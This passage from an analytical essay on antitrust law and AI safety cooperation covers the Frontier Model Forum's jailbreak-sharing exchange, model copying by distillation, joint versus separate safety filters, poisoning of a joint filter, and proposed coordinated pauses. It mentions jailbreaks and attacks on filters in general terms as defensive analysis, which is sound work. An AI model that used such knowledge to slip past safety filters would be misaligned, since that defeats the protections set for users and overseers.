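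A pricing model fails much earlier, because RealPage's landlords could each have set rents using their own records and competitors' advertised rents. The judgment lets RealPage keep selling software that uses roughly those inputs, so it would be hard to argue that the software needed rivals' current leases. The Department of Justice in effect applied a necessity test when it made an exception for the renewal model, which depends on offers that are not public.

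Even where pooling makes a pricing model more accurate, the companies would struggle to show that customers benefit. A drug model that predicts toxicity better can spare patients a harmful medicine, but a rent model that better predicts how much a tenant will pay before moving out mainly helps the landlord. Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison of neighbourhoods suggests that such rent models leave more flats empty, which would weaken any claim by their makers that they reduce vacancies.

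## Sharing safety information among AI developers

Several of the largest AI developers, though competitors, have had an agreement since March 2025 to exchange data on how people attack and misuse their models. They exchange it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The exchange doesn't cover prices or sales, so in that respect it is closer to MELLODDY than to RealPage. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to let competitors coordinate a slower pace of AI development. People discuss both the data exchange and a coordinated slowdown as safety cooperation, but an agreement to slow down restricts output, while pooling incident data doesn't by itself.

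### What developers share now

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that members exchange:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats from people who try to gain access to models or tamper with them
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks

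Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all tied to safety or security. The Forum doesn't explain who checks that they comply. By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum had used shared material to build datasets for testing models, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum reports that members' models became safer as a result but gives no figures.

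Some safety information is more commercially sensitive than the rest. If a developer reports a jailbreak, its rivals learn what to block. If it reports that a model it is still training can break into a well-defended company network, its rivals also learn roughly how capable its next product will be. Competition authorities worry most about this kind of private, firm-specific information about the future.

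Incident reporting differs from sharing among developers because the report goes to a public authority after something has gone wrong. Rivals learn nothing from it unless the authority publishes it. The Frontier Model Forum warns against requiring developers to report information once they share it with each other, since they would then share less.

Developers can also test each other's models without pooling any data. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models in 2025. Felstead would like such tests to cover unreleased models so that they could catch problems earlier, but notes that a competitor with that access might infer market-sensitive information. Independent evaluators could run the same tests. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin,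 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. An evaluator who worked inside several developers would know all their release plans, so the developers would depend on that person's discretion.

#### Copying models through their outputs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In this kind of copying, called adversarial distillation, a company collects a model's answers in bulk, against the owner's terms of service, and trains its own model on them.

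In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told Congress that copying AI models is a safety risk because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copy's maker releases it openly, anyone can misuse it. But copying also takes business from the original developers, so sharing information to stop it protects their revenue as well as the public.

Sharing warnings about copying also involves information about customers. Suppose Dale tells Firth and Glen that it has closed a customer's account for copying. If each decides for itself whether to serve that customer, the warning works much like the Irish insurers' shared fraud records. If the three agree to refuse the customer, that is a boycott, which American courts sometimes condemn per se. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what developers may share under antitrust and export control law, and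 said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

### What a jointly trained filter could reveal

A safety filter is a model that reads a request or an answer and estimates how likely it is to be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum does not describe any filter that its members trained together. The closest practice its rules allow is using shared information to generate synthetic examples, which each member can use to fine-tune its own model against known gaps. The Forum also plans to develop and host more safety tools, which could one day include a joint filter.

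If Dale, Firth and Glen trained a filter on jailbreaks they had already shared, the filter would reveal almost nothing new. The risk comes from training on records they would otherwise keep private, such as customers' conversations. Federated learning would let them do this without handing over the records, but each would still receive the filter's weights.

Dale could then compare the joint filter with one it had trained alone. If the joint filter blocks a trick that Dale has never seen, Firth or Glen has probably encountered it. This is of limited use to Dale, which can already try the trick on Firth's public model. The joint filter would be more useful to a criminal who stole its weights and could study, unnoticed, what it misses at all three companies.

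Release plans might be easier to infer. Suppose Glen plans to launch a voice assistant and starts training the filter on attacks that use recorded speech. The other developers could see changes in how the filter treats speech from one round to the next, months before the launch.

The experiments described earlier measured similar leaks, but on other kinds of data.

| What a rival might learn | Closest measurement | What is still conjecture |
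|---|---|---|
| A member's weak points | Tests for whether a record was in a large language model's training data beat guessing, with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings | That such a test would show which member had suffered an attack |
| Dangerous material in its data | One language model could repeat nearly all of a famous novel | That a model would repeat a document it saw once, or that a filter that returns only a score would reveal text |
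| Its customers | Estimates of the share of female patients in a single owner's data were off by about 3.5 percentage points | That the method would work on one member's customers within a pool |
| Its release plans | In federated training on photographs, a participant noticed when a newcomer began adding pictures of a particular person | That a new type of attack data would reveal a coming product |

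Developers could reduce the risk from dangerous documents by training on synthetic examples, or by keeping the weights on one server and returning only scores. Differential privacy is less suitable because it limits how much any one record can change the model, so the filter can learn very little from an attack that appears in only one report. Members most want to hear about new attacks, which often appear first in a single report.

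### A wider view or a common weakness

Each developer sees only the attacks on its own products, so a filter trained on everyone's reports should miss fewer attacks. But when the shared filter misses one, every developer using it does too. Suppose Dale, Firth and Glen each have a filter that misses 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated. A joint filter might miss only 6%.

| Chance that a given trick works | Three separate filters | One joint filter |
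|---|---|---|
| On at least one developer's model | 27.1% | 6% |
| On all three | 0.1% | 6% |

The joint filter protects much better against someone who wants instructions for a weapon, because that person needs to succeed only once, on any system. Separate filters are better when the harm grows with every system that fails, such as when an attacker wants to hijack AI agents at thousands of companies at once. They are also better for a company that uses Firth's model to check the work of Dale's.

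A determined attacker who tries 20 tricks has a 99.8% chance of beating at least one of the separate filters and a 71% chance of beating the joint one. A trick that beats a separate filter will usually work on only one service, while a trick that beats the joint filter works on all three. But a single repair to the joint filter protects every member.

These figures are invented. Real filters probably miss some of the same things, because developers build them in similar ways. The more their misses overlap, the smaller the difference between the two columns.

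A joint filter has other drawbacks. If one member, or an intruder in its systems, labels some attacks as harmless, the filter learns to let them through for everyone, and secure aggregation would hide whose update was responsible. Every member would also wrongly block the same innocent users. A security tester whose legitimate work Dale blocks can currently try Firth, but if all three developers use one filter, they all refuse, and none can win that customer by judging more carefully.

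Developers can avoid some of these problems by sharing the reports and training separate filters, as the Forum's rules permit. Each developer still learns from every reported attack, but the filters will make somewhat different mistakes. This seems the better design for jailbreaks. A joint filter makes more sense for conversations that developers can't share.

### From shared data to an agreed pause

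A pool of safety data restricts output once its members agree to stop work based on that data. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such an agreement in 2023, and Felstead analyses it under US law. Under the proposal, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses training and release. Other developers are notified and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes only after meeting certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett offered four versions, which differ in what would make developers pause.

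| Why developers would pause | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Public pressure only | Little, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| A contract between the developers | Considerable, because a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se |
| Separate contracts with one auditor, whose finding about any developer obliges the others to pause | It may still work as a limit on output, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help in arguing for the rule of reason |
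| A law or regulation | None, because the developers are obeying the law |

The version with an auditor is a hub-and-spoke arrangement in the antitrust sense, even though the developers sign nothing with one another. Much like members of a cartel, developers who agree to pause have to share an understanding of when to stop, check that the others have stopped, and deter one another from continuing in secret, because each could gain a lead by doing so. Evaluators with employee-like access could do the checking.

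A pause in AI development might still be worthwhile, but its supporters can't cite the exchange of safety information as proof that the law allows it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that firms can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who share jailbreaks can argue that the exchange improves their products, a benefit courts will weigh, but those who agree to slow down because racing is dangerous are making an argument close to the engineers'.

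### The dispute over an exemption

Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Amodei said AI agents could become capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months. Accounts differ on how broad an antitrust exemption he and other developers wanted. Constantin describes a narrow waiver under which governments would only have to permit competitors to hold safety talks. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

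Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes companies that wanted antitrust exemptions so they could agree to limit development. The Forum's members had already been exchanging jailbreaks for months without an exemption.

#### The law already allows narrow cooperation

The case against a new exemption is strongest for exchanges like the Forum's. Felstead, who favours reform, concedes that joint testing, incident sharing and even joint model development are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that most such projects would probably survive the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research ventures are judged by that standard, and it covers experimental testing of models and the exchange of research information. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid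 Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

The Justice Department would probably treat the Forum's reciprocal exchange as concerted action, but knowing a rival's jailbreaks seems unlikely to help a developer raise prices.

A more plausible objection is that the exchange could harm developers outside it. In mid-2026 the Frontier Model Forum had six members, which did not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. A smaller developer without the shared jailbreaks may have to sell a less secure product, much as Irish insurers outside the fraud database were at a disadvantage. The Forum intends to start sharing with other leading AI companies. Opening the exchange to everyone would be unwise, since attackers could also use a collection of working jailbreaks.

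#### Developers need clearer rules

Supporters of reform argue, as ICLE does for joint projects in general, that legal uncertainty deters lawful cooperation. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield had raised the problem in 2021, in a law review article about reconciling competition law with cooperation between AI developers. Felstead thinks that developers under commercial pressure may decide that the cost of an investigation outweighs the benefits of working together. His proposals include the following:

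- The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new collaboration guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research. Felstead thinks the thresholds in the old ones would probably not have helped the leading developers.
- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to protect safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.
- Congress could exempt exchanges of safety information, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did for data about cyberattacks.

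The Law Reform Institute has drafted an exemption of the last kind. It would protect any exchange of "information or assistance" about the risks of advanced models if the purpose was to prevent, investigate or mitigate them. Felstead thinks the draft has considerable merit, but it limits the purpose of an exchange, not its contents. A developer could argue that telling rivals its release date reduces the pressure to rush, and so mitigates a risk. A list of permitted information, like the Forum's, would leave less room for such arguments. The Institute would also let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption covers, but they would have to discover it first.

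Official guidance would not prevent private lawsuits, and one has already been filed. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports a claim that the four companies coordinated to slow development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. Musk and Altman had both publicly endorsed Amodei's call within about a day, but that alone would not satisfy *Twombly*, since each company could have independently decided that slowing down was wise. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", but his specific promise was about access for evaluators.

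#### Officials suspect self-interest

On 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Godoy. He argued that regulation would create barriers to entry that protect established companies, and that an exemption would then let those companies work together. He described this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration later made the same accusation with its "moat-digging" remark, since a moat is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out.

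Others share the suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but also proposes a way to structure safety talks. An antitrust expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

The history is a good reason for caution, but asking for both regulation and an exemption proves little about a company's motive. A company that wanted protection from rivals would ask for both, and so would one that sincerely feared an accident, because a voluntary pause does not bind outsiders and regulation takes time. The proposed terms would be better evidence. Limits that applied only to the most powerful models, expired after a fixed period and left the decision to an outsider would do little to protect established companies, while costly licences for every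 developer would do much more.

The EU has no equivalent waiver. Constantin reported that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and that nobody had asked it for one. The only informal safe harbour the Commission has since created for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Developers that sell in Europe would therefore have to judge for themselves whether an agreement to slow down met the EU's legal conditions.

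#### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Earlier in 2026, some senators were willing to go further than the administration and sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from antitrust agencies. One worried that if safety could justify suppressing competition, companies would ask agencies to accept many other social goals as excuses. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent the risks themselves. The Chamber chose the experts and did not report how many replied, so the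 answers do not show how common these views are among antitrust experts.

Several respondents suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would probably respond to a plan before they carry it out. A letter would suit the Forum's exchange, because members could describe the data, the permitted uses and the recipients in detail, and could ask about distillation separately. It would be much less suitable for an agreed slowdown, because the Department can't change the law against limits on output, and a favourable letter would not stop subscribers from suing.
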